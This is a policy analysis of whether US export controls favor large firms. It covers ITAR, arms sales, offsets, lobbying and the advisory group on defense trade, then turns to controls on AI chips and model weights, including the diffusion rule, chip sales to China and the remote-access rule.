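- **Offers to foreign governments, 2021–22.** Hartung (2022), in *The Impact of U.S. Arms Sales on National and Global Security*, found that over 58% of $101 billion in major arms offers involved weapons made by Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon (now RTX) or General Dynamics. Adding Northrop Grumman could only raise the share.
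- **Approved government sales, fiscal 2019.** Lockheed Martin's share was about $32.4 billion of $68 billion, or 48%, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon Lead in FY ’19 Foreign Military Sales*.
- **Contracts, 2024.** The market research firm Frost & Sullivan estimates that five companies received 92.1% of $23.3 billion in contracts for foreign arms sales. Four of them are primes, but the fifth is General Atomics instead of General Dynamics.

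Hartung's figure is the most useful for judging access to buyers, because it covers offers Washington was prepared to make. The Frost & Sullivan figure is higher partly because it measures contracts, which tend to go to a few very large programs in any one year. None of the three figures covers direct commercial sales, for which the government publishes totals by country but not by company. About 15,220 companies and other organizations were registered for defense trade at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Army Technology, so the primes' share of commercial sales could be quite different.

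### Do the rules favor the primes, or do buyers?

The primes' 58% share abroad is more fairly compared with their position in major weapons at home than with their 30.3% share of all Pentagon contract spending in fiscal 2022. That spending includes fuel, food, health care and office software, which foreign governments have little reason to buy from Washington. At least one of the five was a prime contractor on 74% of the Pentagon's major weapon systems, so the primes don't seem to do better abroad than one would expect from their position at home. The comparison is rough, since 58% is a share of dollars and 74% is a share of programs.

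Recent demand also suggests that large contractors win foreign orders because of what they make. In *Debrief*, Wall reported for Aviation Week that the United States approved the export of more than 27,000 missiles in fiscal 2025, in deals worth over $31 billion including launchers and sensors. The Pentagon counts only three American makers of tactical missiles, so most of these orders could hardly have gone to anyone else. A government that wants a stealth fighter from the United States has to buy it from Lockheed Martin, whichever route it uses.

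The rules still somewhat favor companies that already supply the Pentagon. A foreign government's request normally goes to the office that manages the weapon for the American military. NDIA points out that a product outside the Pentagon's budget may have no such office, so nobody is clearly responsible for moving the request forward. This is a problem for companies like Anduril, whose products often start outside that budget.

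In some large cooperative programs, such as the F-35, the State Department can also replace many separate licenses with one long-term authorization for eligible allies. Few small companies lead these programs, although some supply parts for them.

Both advantages depend on having a Pentagon program, and only indirectly on size. A small company whose radio the Army already buys has an office to handle foreign requests, while Boeing might not have one for an aircraft it developed on its own. But the primes get most of the benefit because they hold most of the major programs. Foreign Military Sales therefore seem to extend the primes' domestic position to foreign markets without strengthening it much.

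Many companies still find the system a burden. In a 2025 NDIA survey, respondents named ITAR most often as a barrier to selling abroad (55%), followed by the slow processing of requests, offers and contracts for government sales (41%).

### When the buyer wants something in return

Many governments will sign a large arms contract only if the seller agrees to invest in their country or buy from local companies. These conditions, called offsets, are easier for a large company to meet.

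Suppose a country orders $1 billion worth of missiles and demands offsets worth half the price. The seller has to find $500 million of suitable purchases or investments there. A prime can buy local parts for several of its weapons, move some assembly to the country or pay for a research center. It probably also has staff who arrange such deals for other customers. A company with one product and one factory has much less to offer. Sellers can still face offset demands when they sell through the Pentagon, because the US government leaves offset agreements to the contractor and the buyer.

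Small exporters often avoid these demands, since governments usually make them only for large contracts. Small companies that supply primes may be worse off. If a prime promises to buy $50 million of wiring from a company in the buyer's country, an American supplier may lose that order even if it never tried to export anything. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because companies generally keep the details of their offset agreements confidential.

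### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

Since 2024, American companies registered with the State Department have been able to send many military goods and much technical data to approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom without a license. The exemption doesn't cover items on a list of excluded technologies. The Commerce Department has also used approved-user schemes for AI chips.

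There is no minimum size for joining. Small companies may benefit more from each license they avoid. The 2007 space industry survey suggested that a license costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one, but for a much smaller sale.

Small Australian companies have won approval under a similar, older scheme, a defense trade treaty with the United States. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Community Member List* (2025) names the approved members. Apart from government agencies and police units, it has about 90 companies. Boeing's Australian subsidiary is on it, but so are Black Cat Systems and Secure Hard Drive Destruction. Many of the others also appear to be small, though the list does not give their size. It does not show how many small American exporters use the newer exemption.

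The exemption also leaves out many of the most valuable goods. NDIA says the list of excluded technologies is too broad and covers items essential to trade with the two countries. Greenwalt told senators that the exemption had mainly made it easier to transfer older or less important technology.

It also does not remove the conditions attached to Foreign Military Sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* notes that joint AUKUS projects may involve government sales as well as commercial ones. A company that sells drone parts directly to an Australian manufacturer may therefore save more time than a prime contractor whose missile sales must go through the Pentagon.

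### What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered faster arms sales in April 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* (2025), led to the revised list of weapons reserved for government sales. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, said that reserving fewer types of weapons would create more opportunities for commercial sales. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress asked for a further review of the list to identify weapons that companies could sell directly.

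The order also told officials to choose priority countries and weapons, plan one electronic system for tracking both kinds of sale, and consider exports earlier in weapons design. Designing for export early can avoid a costly redesign, and Defense Archives reports that $500 million is going to a program for this purpose. That money mainly helps companies whose weapons the Pentagon is already developing.

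The order could not by itself raise the dollar thresholds at which Congress must be notified of a sale. Those thresholds have not changed since 2003, and a bill to raise them was still pending in the House in the spring of 2026. Raising them would speed up many medium-sized deals, but small companies would gain little directly, since few of their sales are large enough to require notification.

A second order, in February 2026, made expanding American weapons production a central aim of arms sales. *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Pentagon until June to draw up a catalog of weapons that the government would encourage allies to buy. It also called for the government to do more to promote American weapons and gave priority to countries that invest in their own defense. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare,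 2026) criticizes the order for not mentioning human rights.

A catalog based on the weapons most important to American military plans will probably include many of the primes' products. The order also lists an aim of attracting new companies to the defense industry, but it sets no target for them and gives them no separate way to sell abroad. A newcomer could still benefit if its drone were included in the catalog, because American officials would then promote it to foreign governments.

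Foreign governments may not respond as the White House hopes. *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (Fang, 2026) argues that the strategy will work only if allies keep taking on more of the cost of defense. But allies that spend more can also afford to build their own weapons or buy elsewhere. The Stimson Center reports that several countries have chosen to leave the international F-35 program, and that political leaders from Europe to Latin America want to depend less on American suppliers.

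## Who shapes the control lists, and in which direction?

Defense companies influence the control lists through formal comments, an official advisory group and lobbying. For at least two decades, the primes and their trade associations have mostly used that influence to ask for looser controls and faster licenses. There is very little evidence that they have asked for controls on their competitors. The fourth of the five claims, that primes shape the control lists, is therefore partly right, but they mostly try to loosen the controls that supposedly protect them.

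### How the list changes

The State Department maintains the Munitions List in consultation with the Pentagon and other agencies. The Arms Export Control Act requires a periodic review for items that no longer belong on the list, as the State Department (2025) noted when it revised the list that August, but it doesn't require a similar review for items to add. The Act also requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before removing an item, and it bars courts from reviewing a decision to list one. A company that disagrees with a listing therefore has to persuade officials or Congress.

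For most revisions to the U.S. Munitions List, the State Department publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. The August 2025 rule revised 15 of the list's 21 categories. It removed lead-free birdshot and some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming, because officials decided that these no longer gave the United States a "critical military or intelligence advantage", according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR* (2025). It also added certain advanced aircraft parts and large uncrewed underwater vehicles with particular military features. Years of industry pressure have therefore not simply made the list shorter, and Stagg (2025) argues in *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* that more additions are likely.

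Companies can try to influence the control lists at several stages. A company that thinks its product does not belong on the list can ask for a commodity jurisdiction determination, as the valve maker described earlier did. Like anyone else, it can comment on a proposed rule. It can also lobby Congress, which put satellites back on the list in 1999 over the industry's objections and in 2013 let the president take them off again. Finally, one of its employees can join the committee that advises the State Department on arms exports.

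### The Defense Trade Advisory Group

That committee is the Defense Trade Advisory Group, which the department renewed in March 2026. It can have up to 50 members and costs about $230,700 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Renews Defense Trade Advisory Group Membership* (2026). Members are unpaid and cover their own travel, which is easier for a compliance director at Boeing than for the owner of a machine shop.

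An assistant secretary of state appoints the members for two-year terms. The group's responsibilities include licensing procedures, government arms sales and technical questions about the Munitions List. In its call for applications, the State Department (2026) said it expects members who represent an organization to express that organization's point of view, so Lockheed Martin's representative is expected to speak for the company.

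The primes hold few of the seats, however. Two past rosters, the State Department's *DTAG Membership 2008-2010 Term* and the State Department's *DTAG Committee Members 2012-2014 Term*, list each member's employer:

| Type of member | 2008–2010 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The five primes | 4 | 5 |
| Other companies | 15 | 20 |
| Consultants and law firms | 7 | 10 |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | 5 |
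| Trade associations and others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 43 |

Some employers could fit more than one category, but the primes had about 12% of the seats in both terms. Boeing was the only prime without a seat in 2008–2010. Many of the other companies were also large, such as Honeywell and, in the later term, Intel. They included the American subsidiaries of BAE Systems and EADS, which compete with the primes for foreign orders. The primes would find it hard to use such a committee against their rivals when some of those rivals also have seats on it.

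Seat counts may understate the primes' influence, because consultants and lawyers on the committee may have primes as clients. A Raytheon executive was vice-chair in 2012–2014. Membership is fairly stable. Half of the 32 people on the earlier roster were also on the later one, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2020) announced that one of its partners had been on the committee for 20 years. Neither roster lists anyone from a human rights or arms control organization. Both are more than a decade old, so the current membership may differ.

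The State Department sets many of the group's tasks. For a meeting in December 2024, it asked for advice on reporting rules for arms brokers and on obstacles to producing weapons jointly with other countries, according to WorldECR's *State Department seeks industry input on defence export controls reform* (2024). Members recommended scaling back the reporting rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Posts White Papers From Last Advisory Group Plenary* (2025).

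Some of the group's advice has shaped later proposals. Smith (2026), in *State Department Opens Applications for Defense Trade Advisory Group*, credits it with supporting efforts to simplify Part 130 of ITAR, which requires exporters to report commissions and foreign political contributions connected with arms sales. In June 2026 the department proposed replacing reports on individual transactions with one annual filing and raising the reporting thresholds for the first time since 1993, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Department Proposes ITAR Part 130 Amendments to Reduce Defense Sales Reporting* (2026). These changes would reduce exporters' paperwork but would not remove any weapons from the Munitions List.

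### What companies ask for

Large defense companies and industry trade groups spent roughly $170 million on lobbying in the three years to 2013, or about $57 million a year, according to a ProPublica analysis reprinted in IVN's *In Big Win for Defense Industry, Obama Rolls Back Limits on Arms* (2013). The figure is old and covers more than the five primes, and most of the money may have gone to issues other than export controls. American lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so they can't be used to work out the share that went to export controls.

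Companies' lobbying requests are more informative than their lobbying spending. A company might ask the government to loosen export controls on its own products, process its license applications faster, or restrict its rivals. Only the last request fits the argument that prime contractors use the rules against smaller competitors.

The Aerospace Industries Association's *An Industry Perspective* mostly calls for faster licensing. The association, which represents large and small manufacturers, wanted alerts when an application was running late and clearer rules on which agencies had to review it. One member said its export agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom took about 140 days on average in 2022. Another submitted two identical applications for different customers. One licensing officer sent the first on for review, while a colleague returned the second with instructions to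 change its format. The company complied, and the new version went to the first officer, who did not understand the format and asked for the original one.

The paper also asks for looser controls, including wider license exemptions for close allies and an updated Munitions List. It argues that officials waste time reviewing technology in which the United States has no advantage. It does not call for any tighter controls. The association expected its proposals to help small and medium-sized companies especially.

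Such requests can take decades to succeed. In the early 2000s, the Bush administration tried to waive licenses for some exports to Australia and the United Kingdom, but Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, blocked the plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Industry Gears Up for “Phase Two” of Arms Export Control Reform* describes how the aerospace association prepared a new campaign in 2006, in which it planned to draft an export control law itself. The two countries received the exemption in 2024. The proposal to raise the thresholds for notifying Congress of arms sales was already controversial in 2006 and was still pending in 2026.

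The primes were also involved in the recent sales reforms. In 2025 representatives of RTX, Lockheed Martin, Boeing and L3Harris, another large contractor, told a House task force which regulations they wanted changed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Arms Sales Task Force Hosts Roundtable with Defense Industry Leaders*. The companies again wanted less red tape for themselves. The meeting took place a month after President Trump ordered faster arms sales, so it cannot have prompted the order, but it may have influenced the legislation the task force was preparing.

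### Export Control Reform

The largest loosening of the Munitions List began in 2009, when the Obama administration started a review called Export Control Reform. Its slogan was "higher fences around fewer items," meaning strict controls on the most sensitive weapons and lighter ones on the rest. From October 2013, thousands of aircraft parts, such as propeller blades, brake pads and tires, moved to the Commerce Department's rules, while fighters and drones stayed under ITAR.

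Industry had long wanted looser rules. IVN reported that Lockheed Martin, Textron and Honeywell had lobbied on the reform, and satellite makers had persuaded Congress to let their products benefit from it. But earlier industry proposals had focused on speeding up the State Department's system. Moving whole categories to Commerce became the main aim only under Obama, and the military supported it because it would make allies easier to arm.

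The reform is some evidence against the theory that large contractors want to keep ITAR as a barrier against small ones. One of the National Association of Manufacturers' main complaints was the registration fee, which is hardest on small companies. Lockheed Martin lobbied for the reform, which freed many small companies from paying the fee. It would have had little reason to do so if it had valued the fee as a way to keep them out. But Lockheed Martin also buys parts from small manufacturers, so it could gain from its suppliers' lower costs even if it did not want new competitors.

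Industry did not get everything it asked for. Draft rules moving firearms to the Commerce Department were ready in mid-2012, but the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security opposed early versions. After the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, that December, the Obama administration published no proposal. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun makers' trade group, said his industry was disappointed. Keane was a member of the Defense Trade Advisory Group at the time, but this evidently did not give him enough influence to get the rules proposed. The Trump administration moved most non-military firearms to Commerce in 2020.

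### The intrusion-software control

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control surveillance technology, after governments in Egypt, Syria and elsewhere used Western products against their own citizens. One of the new controls covered the tools and technology for creating and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defenses to extract data or change how a program runs.

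Britain and France had proposed the surveillance controls, and the European Union adopted them in 2014 with little controversy. The Commerce Department instead published a draft rule for comment in 2015, an unusual step for a Wassenaar decision. The response was overwhelmingly negative, according to *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor 2016). Google, Microsoft and Symantec objected, as did civil society groups and members of Congress, because they feared the rule would hinder security research. A researcher who finds a software flaw often has to send the details to people in other countries, and the draft could have required a license for that.

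In March 2016 the government said it would ask the other members to remove the control. The members instead narrowed it in December 2017, adding exceptions for reporting security flaws and responding to cyberattacks. An American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The companies that clearly helped to change an international control list in this case were software firms rather than weapons makers, and they wanted a narrower rule. Their success is weak evidence of capture, because independent researchers and civil society groups wanted much the same thing.

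### Have contractors asked for controls on their rivals?

None of the campaigns described above included a request to restrict a smaller American competitor, and no well-documented example of a prime contractor making such a request stands out in the history of the Munitions List.

One reason may be that the list describes products, not companies. If Lockheed Martin persuaded officials to tighten the rules for a rival's missile, its own similar missiles would probably come under the same rules. The 2025 control on large underwater vehicles, for instance, applies to any American manufacturer whose vehicle has the listed features. A contractor would have more reason to request tighter rules for a new technology that it did not sell. It could easily make that request in private and present it as a national security concern, so the lack of documented cases does not prove that nobody has tried.

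Companies want foreign competitors to face the same restrictions they do. Pryor found that both governments and industry representatives want an "equal playing field" for exporters. According to a 2009 National Research Council report that Pryor quotes, some Wassenaar members suspect the United States of using export controls to protect its lead in high technology. But the report also concluded that the growing gap between American controls and other countries' was putting American exporters at a disadvantage.

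### Stigler and Long

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A company may want a subsidy, for example, or a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out. A small group of companies with a lot at stake will usually organize better than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

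Export controls reverse this pattern. Pryor cites the political scientist Richard Cupitt's observation that they impose concentrated costs, often on powerful industries, while the whole country shares the security benefits. Stigler's reasoning about organized groups would then predict strong pressure for looser controls, and the defense industry has applied such pressure. His account of companies seeking barriers to entry fits much less well. Small exporters bear a heavier compliance burden, but that doesn't show that large exporters asked for it.

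William J. Long argued in *U.S. Export Control Policy* (1989) that executive agencies, with their own views about security and foreign policy, had shaped the policy more than interest groups had. Pryor compares exports to China from the United States, Britain and Japan, and argues that licensing decisions depend on economic and security interests and also on how closely defense agencies are involved.

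Long's argument explains the timing of Export Control Reform better than Stigler's. Industry had lobbied for looser rules for years, but large changes came when the White House and the military wanted them too. Neither account explains the 1999 satellite law or Hyde's victory over the license waivers, when Congress imposed its own view on both industry and the president. The history suggests that the executive branch usually decides the direction of policy, companies influence the details, and Congress occasionally stops both.

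### What tariff exemptions suggest about political influence

Lobbying's effect on the control lists is hard to measure because the lists rarely change and each change applies to many companies at once. Tariff exemptions are easier to study. When the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it let companies request exemptions for particular products, so researchers can compare companies that got one with those that did not.

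Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined about 7,000 of these requests, of which officials approved 14.6%. They compared the results with companies' lobbying and campaign donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. This makes it less likely that companies had donated because they wanted an exemption. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a company and the average, changed the chance of approval as follows:

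| Increase in | Change in chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 percentage points |

Donations to the president's party raised the average chance of approval by about a quarter, from 14.6% to 18.5%. Donating to Democrats lowered a company's chances, which would not be expected if donations only helped companies explain their case to politicians. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. Still, requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed, and the researchers estimate that total approvals would have been only about a tenth lower without political connections.

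Tariffs are an imperfect proxy for export controls. Officials can grant a tariff exemption to one company as a favor, but removing an item from the Munitions List helps every company that makes it. A mistaken export decision can also put weapons in an enemy's hands, a risk that tariff exemptions don't carry. Export licenses are a closer comparison, because each covers a particular company's sale. But the 2007 space industry survey found that denials are rare, so connections can hardly make approval much more likely. They might make it faster, which would be worth a lot to a company competing for a contract, but the tariff study cannot show whether they do.

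### What limits companies' influence

The same study found no link between donations and approvals in a separate exemption program for steel and aluminum. The Commerce Department ran that program and an inspector general oversaw it, while the program for Chinese goods had no effective oversight. The programs differed in other ways too, so oversight may not fully explain the difference in results, but the contrast suggests that political favoritism depends partly on how officials make decisions.

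Decisions about the Munitions List have some protection of this kind. Officials are supposed to ask whether an item gives the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage, so a company gets further by showing that foreign competitors already sell the same thing than by complaining about lost revenue. An executive of the aerospace association admitted in 2013 that "we really did not move the needle at all" with complaints about money. But the criteria leave room for judgment. Members of the association have complained that reviewers interpret "specially designed" inconsistently, and that officials treat some parts as controlled even though the published list does not seem to cover them. Unclear rules favor companies that can afford former officials and specialist lawyers.

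Review by several agencies is probably a stronger restraint, because a company has to convince people with different priorities. Pentagon engineers and the National Security Agency review some license applications, and the Aerospace Industries Association complains that they generally take much longer than other reviewers. That complaint suggests industry doesn't control them. But agencies can also lose the argument. Steven Pelak, who had overseen export prosecutions at the Justice Department, said in 2013 that the views of enforcement agencies "haven't won the day" on Export Control Reform. He expected the changes to make smuggling harder to investigate, because there would be fewer license records.

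Public comments let outsiders see what companies want and object to it, as the security researchers did in 2015. The State Department often invites comments on changes to the Munitions List, but it treats arms export rules as a foreign affairs function, which exempts them from the usual legal requirement to do so. It can also issue a rule before taking comments, as it did in July 2026 with an interim final rule removing silencers for non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the list. It accepted comments until August 24 and set the rule to take effect on November 20, so opponents could only try to reverse a decision the department had already made.

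## Which AI firms gain and lose under controls on chips and models?

American controls on AI chips treat companies differently mainly based on where they are headquartered, not how large they are. Chip makers have lost sales to China, and Chinese AI developers have lost access to chips. American frontier AI firms have probably gained, mostly because their Chinese rivals have less computing power. Of these controls, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have helped large companies the most, but the government announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The rule also required licenses for some model weights, but the government has since removed that requirement. So the restrictions that the fifth claim compares with ITAR exist for chips but not for models.

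### Four years of chip controls

The first rules, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, parts for that equipment, and chip design software. The United States and its allies were well ahead of China in all four. A leading reason for the rules was China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The controls also reach many chips made abroad, because most foreign factories depend on American software and technology.

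The Commerce Department has revised the controls repeatedly since then:

| Date | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | In force, much amended |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, and licenses for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China | In force |
| December 2024 | Wider reach over foreign-made products | In force, with later changes |
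| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Never enforced; mostly rescinded on November 19, 2026 |
| January 2025 | Customer checks by chip factories and packaging companies | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for some chip sales to China | In force |
| November 2026 | Selection of 33 teams to export packages of American AI | Under way |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | In force since November 19 |

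The October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November. Without it, a Chinese company could have bought restricted chips through a subsidiary in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule on customer checks, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, covers companies that design chips and have a factory make them. Unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", the factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-center chip until it has evidence to the contrary. Established designers with approval avoid this presumption, so it mainly hinders newer ones.

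### A Polish data center under the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer and the destination. It divided countries into three tiers. The top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have kept almost unrestricted access. The bottom tier, made up of China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes, would have remained largely cut off. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel and Singapore. A company's treatment depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany would not have counted as German.

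The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translated the limits into numbers of advanced chips, at what works out to about 15,800 TPP each. A data-center company in Poland would have had four ways to get computing power:

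1. It could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a license. These chips did not count against Poland's quota.
2. For a larger order, the seller needed a license. The Commerce Department would normally approve it until Poland's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 chips, and would normally refuse after that. Poland could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls and technology security.
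3. It could apply to become an approved "national" operator. It could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside Poland's quota.
4. It could rent chips from an American or allied cloud company with "universal" approval, which could build data centers in Poland without a separate license for each shipment. Those chips did not count against the quota either.

Universal approval was open to companies headquartered in top-tier countries. Companies from any country outside the bottom tier could seek national approval, which covered one country at a time, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Both required strict security, including compliance with FedRAMP High, a federal standard for cloud services. The criteria for national approval filled more than two pages of small print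 in the Federal Register.

Universal approval favored large companies because its limits were percentages. A company could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. For two American companies whose chips are all equally powerful, the limits would be:

| Chips owned worldwide | Minimum in the United States | Maximum outside the top tier | Maximum in one middle-tier country |
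|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |

With universal approval, the larger company could put 70,000 chips in Poland, more than Poland's entire quota for companies without approval. The smaller company could put only 700 there, fewer than the 1,700 that a local buyer could get each year without a license, so small companies would have had little use for universal approval.

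National approval had no such percentage rules, so it might have suited a small American company better. But the company would still have had to meet the security requirements, and many of the costs of doing so would be about the same for 5,000 chips as for 100,000.

The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. A frontier AI firm that rented its computing power would have relied on its cloud company to get that approval, so owning data centers mattered more than having the best model.

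### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also required a license to export a model's weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the weights were published or the model was less powerful than the best one with published weights. Small developers would probably have stayed well below the threshold, so the companies that had to comply were mostly frontier AI firms.

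American and allied companies could send their model weights to most countries without a license if they stored them in facilities that met U.S. security standards. An Israeli developer could not use this exception. If it had trained its model on controlled chips, the United States claimed authority over the weights even if the model had never been there, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse a license to send them to another middle-tier country. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that the department could enforce this rule abroad.

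Frontier AI firms would have paid for extra security, but they would have had an easier way to deploy their models overseas than many foreign rivals. This largely fits the argument about prime contractors, but the exception depended on a company's nationality, so an American newcomer that trained a large enough model would also have qualified.

### What came after the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Allied governments had reason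 to object, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the rule's top tier.

No single rule took its place, and the government has negotiated separate deals with some countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that will let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI".

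Dropping the diffusion rule also left exporters unsure whether an older control still applied. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies outside China into a section that the government was no longer fully enforcing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the requirement still applied, but it was published on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

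### Chip sales to China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. It had previously refused most applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application on its merits if the chip is below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. The seller must show that:

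- exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that their chips need;
- it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment.

These terms help American cloud companies and AI developers of any size, because Chinese buyers have to wait behind them. They also help chip makers, especially established ones. A company can send China up to half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, so one that has shipped 1 million can send up to 500,000, while a startup that has shipped 2,000 can send up to 1,000. The terms also cover only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so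 a company that launched its first chip in 2027 could not use them.

The Bureau's stated purpose for the rule was to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. The cutoff date and the 50% cap both serve that purpose, but they also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Nothing in the rule suggests that the Bureau meant to protect established chip makers.

Chinese companies can still find it harder to get an H200 chip abroad than in China. If a Chinese company wants the chip for a data center in Malaysia, the US Commerce Department's default remains to refuse the license.

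### Packages of American AI

The American AI Exports Program promotes complete AI systems to foreign buyers. Teams of companies supply the hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department selected 33 teams led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

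American trade officials help the selected teams find customers but do not give them contracts. The government also gives the teams priority when it reviews their exports, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). That priority could be worth more than the help finding customers when ordinary licenses take many months.

The program doesn't formally exclude small companies. Armada, a San Francisco infrastructure company much less well known than Microsoft, announced that it would lead a team (Armada, 2026). But assembling a complete system is easier for a company that already works with suppliers of every part. The Commerce Department planned to open a second route on November 30 for teams with a particular overseas deal in mind. Those teams would need to supply only the parts that the deal required, which should suit smaller companies better.

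How much participants gain depends on whether the program leads to new sales. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become a way to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The main benefit would then be a faster license.

### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent advanced chips that they could not buy. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Gibson Dunn reported in 2025 that the chip controls had led companies in restricted countries to rely more on foreign data centers and cloud services.

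The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 of the chips behind the White House's 2025 figures. The computing power of linked data centers is counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

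The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted to prohibited users. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in those countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments. American cloud and data-center companies, including small ones, can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian competitors.

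The rule may also affect overseas data centers' past business. Morrison Foerster notes that the government makes "significant but contestable" statements about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Companies that thought they had followed the 2009 advice now face some risk of enforcement.

### Who gains, and did the government intend it?

The table gives the main effects on each kind of company. Small American firms include AI developers, data-center companies and chip designers.

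| Measure | Chip makers | Large cloud companies | Frontier AI firms | Small American firms | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022–2024 | Lose Chinese sales | Could still rent chips to Chinese customers | Chinese rivals have fewer chips | Chip suppliers lose Chinese sales | Chinese developers lose chips |
| Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Quotas on sales to most countries | Easier expansion abroad | Easier export of weights than many rivals, but higher security costs | Small orders exempt; little use for universal approval | Quotas in most countries |
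| China sales terms | Regain some Chinese sales | Served before Chinese buyers | Served before Chinese buyers, but Chinese rivals get more chips | AI developers served before Chinese buyers; new chip makers excluded | Chinese developers can buy some chips |
| Export program | Marketing help and priority reviews | The same, and some lead teams | Can supply models to a team | Can join a team | More American systems to buy and to compete with |
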